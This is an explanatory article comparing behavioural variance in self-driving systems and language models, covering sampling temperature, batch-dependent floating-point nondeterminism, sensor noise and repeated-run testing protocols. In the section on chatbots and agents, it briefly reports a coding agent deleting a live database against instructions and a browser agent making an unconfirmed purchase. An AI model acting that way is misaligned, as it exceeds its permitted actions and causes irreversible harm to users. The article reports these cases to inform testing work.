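# How the behaviour of self-driving and language systems varies, and what that means for safety testing and trust

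## How learned behaviour differs from rule-based control

For a long time, engineers automated machines by writing down what they should do. Thermostats and simple cruise controls are rule-based controllers, which follow conditions and formulas that someone chose and other people can look up. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Its designers choose the general form of a mathematical function, usually a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Self-driving systems and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) are learned systems, though many self-driving systems still contain hand-written parts.

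Learning lets a machine handle situations that nobody could list in advance, but the resulting behaviour isn't written down for people to look up. The machine can respond differently to the same stretch of road or the same question at different times, and testers, regulators and passengers have to find out by trial how large the differences are and whether they matter.

### One braking decision, made three ways

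Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a van that has stopped in its lane. A simple rule-based controller divides the gap by the closing speed to get the time to collision. It brakes when that time falls below a threshold, say two seconds. At 36 metres, the time to collision is 2.4 seconds, so the controller does not brake. Just inside 30 metres, the time drops below two seconds and the controller applies the brakes. If the car slows at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 19 metres to stop, which leaves a gap of roughly 11 metres.

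An engineer can inspect all of this. If the car braked late, the engineer can use the log to check whether the sensors overestimated the gap or two seconds was too short, and anyone can work out on paper what a new threshold would do. The rule switches abruptly, so gaps of 30.1 and 29.9 metres give opposite actions, but the engineer knows exactly where the switch happens. The weakness is that the rules don't cover every situation. This controller brakes for a drifting plastic bag if the sensors report an obstacle, and it has no rule for a police officer waving traffic round the van.

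A learned driving system may have no braking rule and no variable for time to collision. In a talk transcribed by CEO Interviews, Ashok Elluswamy, who heads AI at Tesla, describes a single large network that takes in pixels and other sensor data and produces the next action. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA that produces a plan of 64 steps, a tenth of a second apart, each with an acceleration and a path curvature. Braking for the van appears in the plan as a run of negative accelerations. The engineer can log the camera images and the plan, and can read every parameter, but each parameter contributes a little to the response to a great many scenes, so reading them does not reveal where the car will brake. The practical way to find out is to run the network on many scenes. Some developers also keep intermediate results that a person can check. *Demonstrably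 Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a model that outputs explicit objects and road layout alongside its internal numbers, so an engineer can at least see whether the system detected the van.

The parallel in text is a language model that continues the sentence "The van ahead has stopped, so the driver should". The model computes a score $z_i$ for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, a word or piece of a word) and converts the scores into probabilities:

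$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature, $T$, controls how far the probabilities spread out. If the model gives "brake" 70%, "slow" 20% and "swerve" 10% at $T = 1$, the same scores give about 86%, 11% and 3% at $T = 0.6$. The program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. In about three of every hundred runs at the lower temperature, it would pick "swerve", and the rest of the text would build on that word. An operator can also turn off the random draw so that the program always picks the most likely word. An engineer with access to the model can read the probabilities exactly, but they don't explain why "swerve" gets 3% rather than 30%.

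Tesla knowingly gave up a design that was easier to inspect. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Elluswamy as saying that the company's earlier, modular approach was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". He seems to have in mind judgements such as whether to cross a solid line to get round a van, and how much room to leave a cyclist while doing it. These are easier to show in examples than to write as thresholds.

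### Deterministic, predictable and reliable are different things

A system is *deterministic* if it gives exactly the same output whenever its complete input and internal state are the same. It is *stochastic* if its outputs follow a probability distribution, so that identical inputs can lead to different outputs, as in a language model with random sampling switched on. *Behavioural variance* is the spread of actions or results over repeated trials of the same task, whatever its source. Even a fully deterministic car will show some variance on a real road, because the light, the traffic and the car's position in the lane differ slightly each time it approaches the same van, so its camera almost never receives the same input twice.

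*Repeatability* is how closely results agree when the same unit is tested repeatedly under the same conditions, such as when one car approaches a dummy van twenty times on the same track in one afternoon. *Reproducibility* is how closely results agree when the unit, day, site, tester or software installation changes. A car whose braking point depends on the height of the sun could have good repeatability but poor reproducibility.

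*Predictability* is how well an observer can say beforehand what a system will do or when it will fail, so it depends on what the observer knows and on the question asked. *Reliability* is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. A tester cannot check a claim of "99% reliable" that gives no conditions or duration.

Researchers use terms such as reliability and predictability in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four properties: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It measures predictability by whether the confidence a language system expresses matches its success rate and distinguishes its successes from its failures. A system that fails the same task on every run gets full marks for consistency under this scheme, so consistency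 alone does not show that a system performs well.

People often treat "deterministic" and "predictable" as the same word. The table separates them.

| | An observer can predict it | An observer cannot predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | The time-to-collision rule, given the measured gap and speed | A fixed neural network whose answer flips on a tiny change of input |
| **Stochastic** | A fair die over many throws | A language model with random draws, on an unfamiliar task |

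The fixed network might compute a braking score from a camera frame, with the car braking when the score exceeds 0.5. It could score one frame at 0.501 and a slightly brighter frame, which no person could tell apart from the first, at 0.499. The network is deterministic, so it always gives the same score for the same frame, but nobody looking at the road could have predicted whether the car would brake. The time-to-collision rule also has a boundary between braking and not braking, which is a line defined by two measured quantities. The network's boundary curves through a space with one dimension for every pixel value, and nobody has mapped it.

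No one can reliably predict a single throw of a fair die, but in 6,000 throws the number of sixes will fall within about 57 of 1,000 about 95% of the time. An insurer or a safety engineer can often work with a known distribution like this. When a language model performs an unfamiliar task, the observer doesn't know the distribution of its responses, and a change in the prompt's wording may shift it.

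Safety is separate from both determinism and predictability. If the threshold in the braking rule is half a second, the car starts braking 7.5 metres from the van and hits it at about 42 km/h. This happens on every trial, and anyone could have calculated it beforehand. A planner that chose at random between two equally safe ways round the van would be stochastic but harmless.

Determinism is still useful for testing. If a tester can restore the complete input of a deterministic system, one run establishes what the system does in that case, and the tester can reproduce any fault it reveals. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the US aviation regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. But that run doesn't show what the system would do if the camera frame were slightly brighter, and small changes like this account for most of the difficulty in testing a learned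 system.

### Who stands between the output and its consequences

Driver assistance, which the industry's scale of driving automation calls Level 2, steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains responsible. A driverless system, such as Waymo's at Level 4, drives within set conditions, and no human has to take over at the wheel. But in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, argues that no car today is truly self-driving, because remote operators watch over all of them. She cites a power outage in San Francisco the previous December, when Waymo's cars stopped in the street and waited for their remote operators.

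Test records of driver assistance mix the system's behaviour with the supervising driver's. If the driver brakes early, the log shows a safe stop but not what the system would have done a second later. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) emphasises this problem, saying that driving without a human exposes situations which a supervisor "might unconsciously smooth over". The measurement problem is real, although Waymo has an interest in the claim because it competes with companies that rely on supervised driving.

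Language systems divide in a similar way, into chatbots and agents. A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. A language agent carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser or a database. Rabanser and colleagues cite cases in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Testing a chatbot means grading its text, but an agent trial leaves an altered database that the tester must restore before the next run. Two runs of an agent can also reach the same end by different routes.

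By this criterion, a self-driving car is closer to an agent than a chatbot is. Cummings's *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) classifies self-driving cars as "agentic AI" because their perception and decision software feeds a control loop that moves a physical machine.

### Cummings's comparison and the reply to it

Cummings compared self-driving cars with chatbots in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023), written after she had served as senior safety adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. She describes a language model as guessing the next word from patterns in its training data, and a driving system as guessing what is in the scene, and how to steer or brake next, from patterns in labelled images. In her view, neither understands the situation as a person would. She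 argues that because no training set contains every possibility, both will meet cases their data did not cover, and that how they then fail is extremely hard to foresee.

Her evidence from the road includes phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. She also describes a March 2023 crash in which a car from Cruise, then a robotaxi operator in San Francisco, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said that its software had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the laser measurements that showed its true position.

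The bus crash supports Cummings's argument well, because the company traced the failure to a guess from familiar cases. Phantom braking is weaker evidence. The number of complaints doesn't give a failure rate without a total to compare it with, and Cummings calls the cause a mystery. An unexplained failure shows that failures are hard to predict, but not that statistical guessing caused them. Her slides *Deploying AI* offer much the same lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker", which includes rule-based controllers. Some of the lessons, such as that coding errors replace driving errors, do apply to those controllers, so those lessons don't depend on the likeness between cars and chatbots.

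In two of her 2023 examples, a car behaves differently on the same road as the sun moves, and a chatbot's reply changes when the user reorders the words of a question. The input has changed in both cases, so a perfectly deterministic system could behave the same way. She later gives a different explanation. The 2025 paper says that neural networks give different outputs every time they run, even on the same input, and in the Physics Today interview she calls them "nondeterministic by design". As a general statement, this is wrong. A neural network is a fixed function once training ends, and the variety in a chatbot's answers comes mainly from random sampling from its output, though numerical effects in the hardware can add more. Someone who believes the networks themselves are random may switch off the sampling and think the problem is solved, while the sensitivity to sun angle and word order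 remains unchanged.

The crash record in the article is also out of date. Waymo (2026) reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and claims that they resulted in fewer injuries than human driving would have. If that is right, it is evidence about reliability, but it does not refute the claim about predictability, since a system can fail rarely and still fail in ways that nobody foresaw.

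The best-known difference between language systems and self-driving systems is the stakes. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* (2024), Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found the California PATH transport research programme, stresses "fundamental differences" between language models that arrange words and machines that drive on public roads. A driving error can kill people who never chose to use the product. Human drivers also set a high safety standard. By his figures, a fatal crash happens about once in 3.6 million hours of driving in the United States, and an injury crash about once in 61,000 hours. He concludes that driving software cannot rely on machine learning alone and needs explicit algorithmic guardrails.

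Shladover does not answer Cummings by name, and the two disagree less than a summary might suggest. Cummings wrote in 2023 that a language model may produce nonsense, while a car can kill. Higher stakes make the same kind of error more harmful, but they don't change the mechanism behind it. Shladover's argument is a stronger objection to applying a chatbot's error rates or test methods to a car than it is to Cummings.

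Waymo points to two further differences, time and the chance to try again. The company says that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate (produce confident fabrications), and that a machine in the physical world has no "refresh" button.

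The argument that users can retry after an error is sound for chatbots but weak for agents. A reader can ask a chatbot again, but the user whose database the Replit assistant deleted had no such option. A self-driving car gets limited retries because it computes a new plan many times a second, so a good plan may replace a bad one before the car has moved two metres. This helps only if the error is brief. A system that misjudges the length of a bus will repeat the error each time it computes a new plan.

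### What large models in cars have changed

Some self-driving systems are now developed using the kind of model behind chatbots, which supports Cummings's claim that cars and chatbots share the same principles. This makes it much harder to object, as a reader reasonably could have when she wrote, that a network which labels pedestrians is only distantly related to one that writes essays. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents EMMA, a Waymo research model based on Google's Gemini that turns camera images and text into future waypoints for the car. Alpamayo-R1 also starts from a vision-language model. Waymo's 2025 account of its own vehicles refers to the driving software's "generative ML model" and describes a component trained using Gemini, which can, for example, prompt the car to take another route when a vehicle is burning ahead. Cummings's remark in 2025 that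 self-driving cars do not contain generative AI, "at least for now", was out of date within months.

Whether a driving model is stochastic depends on its last stage, not on sharing a backbone. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes four designs in use. Some models write their actions as tokens, much as a chatbot writes words. Others compute steering and throttle values directly, score a set of candidate paths, or start from random noise and refine it into a path in steps. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a model with two such stages in parallel. One is a small network that maps the model's internal state directly to throttle and steering values, with no random draw at that point. The other writes out the reasoning word by word. The explanation could therefore in principle vary from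 run to run while the steering stays the same.

The other extreme is Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model whose weights NVIDIA released on 5 August 2026, according to DataNorth's *NVIDIA releases Alpamayo 2 Super for autonomous driving* (2026). NVIDIA's sample code draws a driving path using the same controls as a chatbot, with a temperature of 0.6, a cut-off that keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 98% of the probability, and a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator. Fixing the seed lets a developer repeat a run, but another seed may select a different path from the distribution. NVIDIA's headline accuracy measure compares six predicted paths with the one actually driven and counts only the closest, which gives an average error of 0.911 metres over 6.4 seconds. This measure is generous because a car has to follow one path, which may not be the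 closest of the six.

Hallucination has also carried over from language models to driving models. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained only on example explanations may cite causes that are not in the scene, or give reasons that contradict its planned path. Further training raised the agreement between reasons and actions by 37%, which shows that training on examples alone had not ensured that agreement. A log entry such as "slowing for the stopped van" is only a record of the text the model produced. Finding out whether the van caused the braking requires a separate test, such as rerunning the scene without the van.

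Waymo's point about speed is partly right. NVIDIA measured 99 milliseconds from input to plan for Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle, so a language-based model can now run fast enough to drive. The car in the braking example would travel about a metre and a half in that time. Production designs still compensate for the slowness of large models. Waymo uses a fast sensor-based path for immediate control and a slower language-based one for unusual scenes, and it trains smaller models to imitate its large ones for use in its cars. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super for training smaller models in the same way. The smaller model needs its own trials, because results from the large one may not apply to it.

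The clearest remaining difference is that a driving system can check its model's output against physical limits, which a chatbot that only returns text does not have. Waymo runs a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed path against these limits and traffic law, and can block it. NVIDIA's full driving stack, as described in Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, pairs Alpamayo with a policy and safety evaluator and classical driving software. Both designs are close to what Shladover asked for. Thirumalai says that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar, but Axios notes that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo, and names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the opposite approach. Waymo also describes its checking layer as "AI-based", with techniques that include reinforcement learning (training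 by reward and penalty). Even if the limits are as explicit as the two-second rule, part of the layer that applies them is learned, and an engineer has to test that part by running it.

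## Tracing variation to its sources

When a system gives different results on what looks like the same task, the cause may be a random draw, the order in which the computer does its arithmetic, a slight difference in the input, or a new software version. A tester can separate these causes by holding everything fixed, checking that the system then gives identical results, and letting one cause vary at a time. If the results differ in that first check, something the tester believed to be fixed is still changing.

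| Step | Language system | Self-driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything fixed | Always pick the most likely word, with one request at a time on one machine | Replay recorded sensor data on a bench, with fixed timing and a fixed seed |
| Release the computing conditions | Let the server handle other requests at the same time | Let the software run at its own pace |
| Release the random draw | Turn sampling on | Change the seed, if the planner uses one |
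| Release the input | Reword the prompt | Drive the real route, first in the same light and weather, then in others |
| Release the installation | Use another machine or model version | Use another car or software version |

Testers check the sources with small effects first because a source with a large effect can hide them. With sampling on, nearly every long text differs from the last, so a tester who changes the server's load will see little added effect and may wrongly conclude that load doesn't matter. For a language agent, the fixed starting point also includes the database, the web pages it reads and the date on the computer's clock.

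### The random draw

Suppose a language model continues the sentence "The road ahead is" and gives a score of 2 to "clear", 1 to "wet" and 0 to "closed". The formula given earlier turns these scores into the following probabilities at two temperatures:

$$T = 1:\quad \frac{(e^{2},\ e^{1},\ e^{0})}{11.11} = \frac{(7.39,\ 2.72,\ 1)}{11.11} \approx (66.5\%,\ 24.5\%,\ 9.0\%)$$

$$T = 0.5:\quad \frac{(e^{4},\ e^{2},\ e^{0})}{62.99} = \frac{(54.60,\ 7.39,\ 1)}{62.99} \approx (86.7\%,\ 11.7\%,\ 1.6\%)$$

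The chance that two runs pick the same word is the sum of the squared probabilities, or 51% at the higher temperature and 77% at the lower one. If a text contained ten independent choices like this, two runs would agree on all of them about 0.1% of the time at $T = 1$ and 7% of the time at $T = 0.5$. Most words in a real text are much more certain than these, but a few dozen open choices are enough to make an exact repeat of a long reply rare. Lowering the temperature reduces the variation without removing it. Engineers call the setting that turns the draw off "temperature zero".

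An operator can also keep random sampling and make it repeatable by fixing the seed. On a busy server, a request may still get a different random number if its position among the other requests changes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a sampler that avoids this problem by computing each request's random noise from its own seed.

A seed fixes the random number but not the probabilities. In the example, "clear" covers the range from 0 to 0.66524 at $T = 1$, so a random number of 0.66523 selects it. If a tiny change in the arithmetic lowered the probability of "clear" to 0.66522, the same random number would select "wet". *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise treats seeds as the remedy for sampling randomness and deterministic computation as the remedy for numerical differences.

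### Why temperature zero still varies

A model that always takes the most likely word should give the same text every time, but on most servers it doesn't, partly because of rounding. Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, gives an example with three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, so adding 4 three times, one at a time, still gives 1230. If the computer instead adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair, 1230 + 4, still rounds to 1230, but the second pair, 4 + 4, gives 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240. The exact answer is 1242. Real formats keep more digits, but a language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order of addition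 affects the last digits of the result.

A graphics processor does many additions at once, and some operations combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab shows that this popular explanation for why the order varies is wrong for language models, which normally use none of these operations when they generate text. Its engineers multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same bits each time.

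The order depends instead on how many requests the server processes together. Servers group requests from different users into batches because a graphics processor is inefficient when it handles one at a time. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give an example with a row of four numbers, $a$ to $d$, and two processing units. If the batch contains only this row, the software splits it so that both units have work, and the result is $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch contains four rows, each unit takes whole rows and computes $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. These two orders gave 1240 and 1230 above. The number of requests changes from moment to moment as other people use the service, so the order of addition for the same prompt can change too.

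Such a server is still deterministic, but its full input includes other users' requests. Each user controls only a small part of that input and so sees the output vary for no visible reason.

These differences affect the text only when two words have almost equal scores. Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date of 11 May 1918. At the 103rd token, 8 continued with "New York City" and 992 with "Queens, New York", and the 992 split further later on.

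When the engineers switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, all 1,000 texts were identical. A kernel is a small program that runs on the graphics processor, and a batch-invariant one adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. Since the engineers changed nothing else, the result is convincing evidence of the cause. But the experiment used one model and one prompt, so the figure of 80 is not a general rate. It isn't an error count either, because Queens is part of New York City and both continuations are correct.

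### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels take longer because they have to split the work the same way for every batch, whereas an ordinary kernel uses whichever way is fastest for the current one. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after improving part of that version.

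The two open-source serving programs used in most of this work, vLLM and SGLang, now include deterministic modes. *Batch Invariance* describes vLLM's mode as a beta feature, and *Deterministic Inference* lists SGLang's as off by default. LMSYS, the group that published SGLang's results, ran several test cases 50 times each on Qwen3-8B. In normal mode, some cases produced the same text every time, while one produced 18 different texts. In deterministic mode, each case produced only one text, but generation took 24% to 55% longer. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

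In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput, the amount of text a server produces per second, by 24% to 36%. A server slowed by that much takes 32% to 56% longer to do the same work, so the result is closer to LMSYS's than it first appears. They also found that a single request can slow down all the others. A server produced 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests, but about 415 when one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, because the whole batch had to go through the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues report a larger slowdown in their tests, where the time for one generation step with 32 requests rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

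Both groups propose faster methods. Zhao and colleagues fill up each batch with dummy entries so that its size never changes. The standard kernels then always add in the same order, and the step takes 32.6 milliseconds. Gond and colleagues generate text in the usual fast way, recompute it in blocks of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token wherever the two results differ. More than half of their requests needed no correction. Only requests for deterministic output need this check, although in their prototype the check briefly delays other requests too.

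A tester still has to check that a deterministic mode works for the model being tested. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores from recent versions of vLLM and SGLang, bit by bit, while varying the batch, the way the software divided up the prompt, and the use of stored results. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in all 784 comparisons. With Google's Gemma 3 4B, all four showed mismatches in every type of test. In one type, which compared scores computed while writing a text with scores computed while rereading it, vLLM's mode matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons. Mismatched scores don't always change the words, and Qin and colleagues don't claim that each mismatch is a bug. vLLM's list of validated models includes Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, but not Gemma 3. Qin and colleagues also built their own server and proved mathematically,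 under stated assumptions, that its scores don't depend on any of the conditions they varied. The server passed every comparison on seven models, but it runs on a single graphics processor and is slower than the ordinary modes.

Customers who use a model through a company's interface have much less control. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting, along with a "fingerprint" that identifies its server configuration. Its guide says that outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed and fingerprint match, but that OpenAI does not guarantee determinism. Microsoft, which offers the same setting, warns that some variation is not uncommon even when they match. An unofficial post by a user on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the setting as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one.

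Some recent models don't let customers set the temperature either. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, staff of the code editor Cursor confirm that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer accepts a temperature setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting. Without an error message, a tester can easily miss this and might report results "at temperature zero" that the service produced at another temperature. With such models, testers cannot carry out the first step of the diagnosis, so they have to treat the service as stochastic and run each task many times.

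### Where a vehicle's variation comes from

A car's computer serves only that car, so other people's requests don't affect its arithmetic. Some driving models draw their path at random, as NVIDIA's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super does. Fixing the random seed removes that variation. Most of the remaining variation comes from the sensors, the surroundings and the timing.

Sensors produce noise even when nothing in the scene changes. A camera pixel counts particles of light, and the count fluctuates by about its own square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 particles in daylight varies by about 1% from frame to frame, while one that collects 100 at dusk varies by about 10%. These fluctuations are independent, so software can reduce them by averaging neighbouring pixels or successive frames.

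Light and weather are harder to handle because they change whole regions of the image in the same direction. Glare from a low sun is present in every frame, so averaging frames doesn't remove it. Rain blurs the camera's view and scatters a laser scanner's beam. To separate these effects from sensor noise, a tester has to compare runs on one afternoon with runs at other times of day.

Timing can also cause variation, because sensors and software often run at different rates. A camera running at 30 frames per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. If the planning software starts a few milliseconds late, it may use the next frame, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second is half a metre closer to the stopped van. A crowded scene can add to the delay because it takes longer to process. Two runs on the same recording can therefore produce different plans even when every seed is the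 same. A bench replay has to reproduce when each piece of data arrived as well as what it contained.

Cars of the same model also differ slightly. If one car's camera points 0.2 degrees further to the left, and the software doesn't correct for it, an object 36 metres away appears about 13 centimetres out of place. Differences in brakes and tyres can also make the same plan produce different results. From 15 metres per second, a car that slows at 6 metres per second squared stops in 18.8 metres, while one that slows at 5.5 metres per second squared takes 20.5 metres.

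A software update can change more than all of these. Retraining a neural network adjusts many parameters at once, so an update meant to improve the response to cyclists may also change when the car brakes for a van. Test results apply only to the software version tested, and a tester who doesn't record the version may mistake the effects of an update for random variation. Language services have the same problem. According to OpenAI's guide, the numerical configuration of its servers may change a few times a year.

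### How small differences grow

A self-driving system's actions change what its cameras see next, and a language model's words become part of the text from which it predicts the next word. Engineers call an arrangement like this a closed loop. Whether a small difference between two runs matters depends on what the loop does to it. If each step multiplies the difference by a factor $g$, an initial difference $d_0$ becomes

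$$d_n = g^n d_0$$

after $n$ steps. Take two cars whose positions in the lane differ by one centimetre, and suppose that each corrects its steering ten times a second. If $g = 0.9$, the difference after five seconds is a twentieth of a millimetre. If $g = 1.1$, it is 1.17 metres.

In ordinary lane keeping, $g$ is below one because a car that is too far left steers right. This is a large advantage over text generation, and it explains how a car can drive smoothly for hours on noisy sensor data. The correction can fail when a network has learned mainly from recordings of good driving, which contain few examples of a car out of position. As the car drifts, its situation looks less like the training data, and its next action may be worse. Developers can reduce the problem by including recoveries from such positions in the training data.

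A small difference between runs can also grow suddenly at a decision point. Suppose a car approaches a traffic light at 15 metres per second in two runs, but 0.2 seconds later in one than in the other. When the light turns amber, the car is three metres further back in the later run. It goes through the light in one run and stops in the other. It then meets different traffic in each run, and no steering correction can bring the two runs back together.

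A changed word in a language model's reply tends to lead to further changes. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, repeated them on a busy server, and compared the 512-token replies. The replies typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched completely. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately. The model continues from whatever text it has, and nothing returns it to the wording of another run.

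Counting matching tokens exaggerates the consequences of variation for a chatbot, because two replies can say the same thing in different words. For a language agent, a changed word can have lasting effects. If it leads the agent to delete a record in one run and archive that record in the other, all later steps in the two runs work on databases with different contents.

An engineer can replay a car's recorded sensor data through new software to find the first decision that differs from the old software's. After that point, the recording shows only what followed from the old software's actions, so finding out what would have happened next with the new software requires a simulator that responds to the car.

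### Sensitivity that remains without randomness

Fixing the seed, the arithmetic and the timing does not stop a network from changing its answer on a tiny change of input, as with the two camera frames that scored 0.501 and 0.499. For images, part of the reason is the number of pixels. Suppose that a network's braking score is roughly a weighted sum of one million pixel values between 0 and 1, and that the average size of a weight is 0.00001. Changing every pixel by one brightness step out of 256, or about 0.004, is invisible to a person. If the changes happen to match the signs of the weights, they add up to

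$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 \times 0.004 = 0.04$$

which is enough to move a score from 0.48 to 0.52 and across a threshold of 0.5. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the score moves by about 0.00004. Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but for very small changes they often behave much like one. The calculation shows why a system can tolerate a lot of sensor noise and still react to a faint but organised change, such as a shadow or a pattern that an attacker designed.

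Text cannot be changed in equally small steps, because replacing one word gives the model a different sequence of tokens, and it recomputes every later score. "Has the van stopped?" and "The van has stopped, hasn't it?" have the same factual answer, but the second suggests "yes", and in the training data such questions may often have been answered that way. A person can usually ignore the phrasing, but a model may not, and its operator has no general way to tell without trying both.

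A test that repeats one prompt cannot detect sensitivity to rewording. A fully deterministic system might answer nine out of ten wordings of a question correctly. A tester who repeats one of those nine a hundred times will record a hundred correct answers and no variance. Users who each choose their own wording will get a wrong answer one time in ten, and the system will look random to them. Researchers therefore score sensitivity to rewording separately from run-to-run variation.

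### When removing randomness is worth its price

Debugging benefits most from determinism. If a fault appears in 8 of every 1,000 runs, as "New York City" did in the Feynman experiment, an engineer needs about 370 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about another 370 to check a repair. If the system is deterministic and the engineer has the complete input, one run reproduces the fault. Automatic software tests also become easier to interpret, because a changed output means that someone changed the program, the model or the input.

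Developers also want determinism for training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and learns from their scores, but the software that generates the answers often rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. In one experiment at Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when this mismatch was left uncorrected. It ran smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly, and a statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

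For audits and incident investigations, determinism lets an outside party rerun a disputed request and confirm that the model produced the recorded answer. But the operator must have had the deterministic mode on at the time of the incident. If a server produced a harmful answer in its ordinary mode, switching on determinism afterwards will produce the same text on every rerun, but that text may differ from the one the user received. The investigator also needs the same model, software and type of hardware, since Qin and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both exclude changes in these from their guarantees. For a car, the equivalent is a complete log of sensor data, arrival times, seeds and software version. An operator who cannot do all this can at least store every output, which shows what the system did but not whether it would do the same thing again.

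Making a model's answers repeatable does not necessarily lower its error rate. Consider two questions with one-word answers, where the model gives the correct word a probability of 70% on the first and 30% on the second, and a single wrong word gets the rest. With sampling at $T = 1$, the model answers correctly half the time on average. At temperature zero, it is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second, so it still gets half right. Temperature zero does better on a set of questions where the correct answer is usually the model's most likely one, but this is because it chooses the most likely word, not because its answers are repeatable. A fixed seed at $T = 1$ would make the answers just as repeatable without this benefit.

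Removing randomness can make some errors worse. A user who gets a wrong answer from a sampling system may get a correct one by asking again, whereas a deterministic system will repeat the mistake for everyone who sends the same prompt. A fixed seed can also hide faults from a tester. If a planner chooses a dangerous path once in 200 draws, a test with one seed has a 99.5% chance of missing it, however many times the tester repeats the run. Anyone who releases such a planner with varying seeds has to test it with many seeds and use a fixed seed to reproduce the faults they find.

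## Measuring run-to-run variation in a language system

Customers of a commercial language model usually can't switch off its variation, so they have to measure it by giving the system the same tasks several times. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University observe, however, that tests of language agents typically report one accuracy figure from one run. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which examines agents for clinical work, concludes that a single run can show whether an agent was right but not whether it is consistent.

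### The repeated-run protocol

1. Choose tasks that resemble the system's intended work, and check that their answer keys are correct.
2. Write down the model version, the software around the model, the tools and every setting, and keep them the same for the whole test.
3. Run each task K times. Start each run with an empty conversation and a fresh copy of any database that the agent can change.
4. For every run, record whether the system succeeded, which actions it took and in what order, what the run cost, and how confident the system claimed to be.
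5. Repeat the tasks with reworded prompts. Then go back to the original prompts and introduce faults into the tools, so that each batch of runs changes only one thing.

Rabanser and colleagues followed this pattern with K = 5. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, which removes the random draw but not the numerical differences caused by other users' requests. For the reworded prompts, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user. A full-sentence question about the population of France's capital became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" In another batch, they changed the format of dates and the names of data fields. After each task, they had the agent rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

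The fault test was milder than it sounds. The software triggered a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, on 20% of tool calls. But in the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing an error to the agent. The agent therefore receives an error on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Anyone who copies this test should count the faults that reach the agent, not those the software triggers.

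### Two agents with the same average

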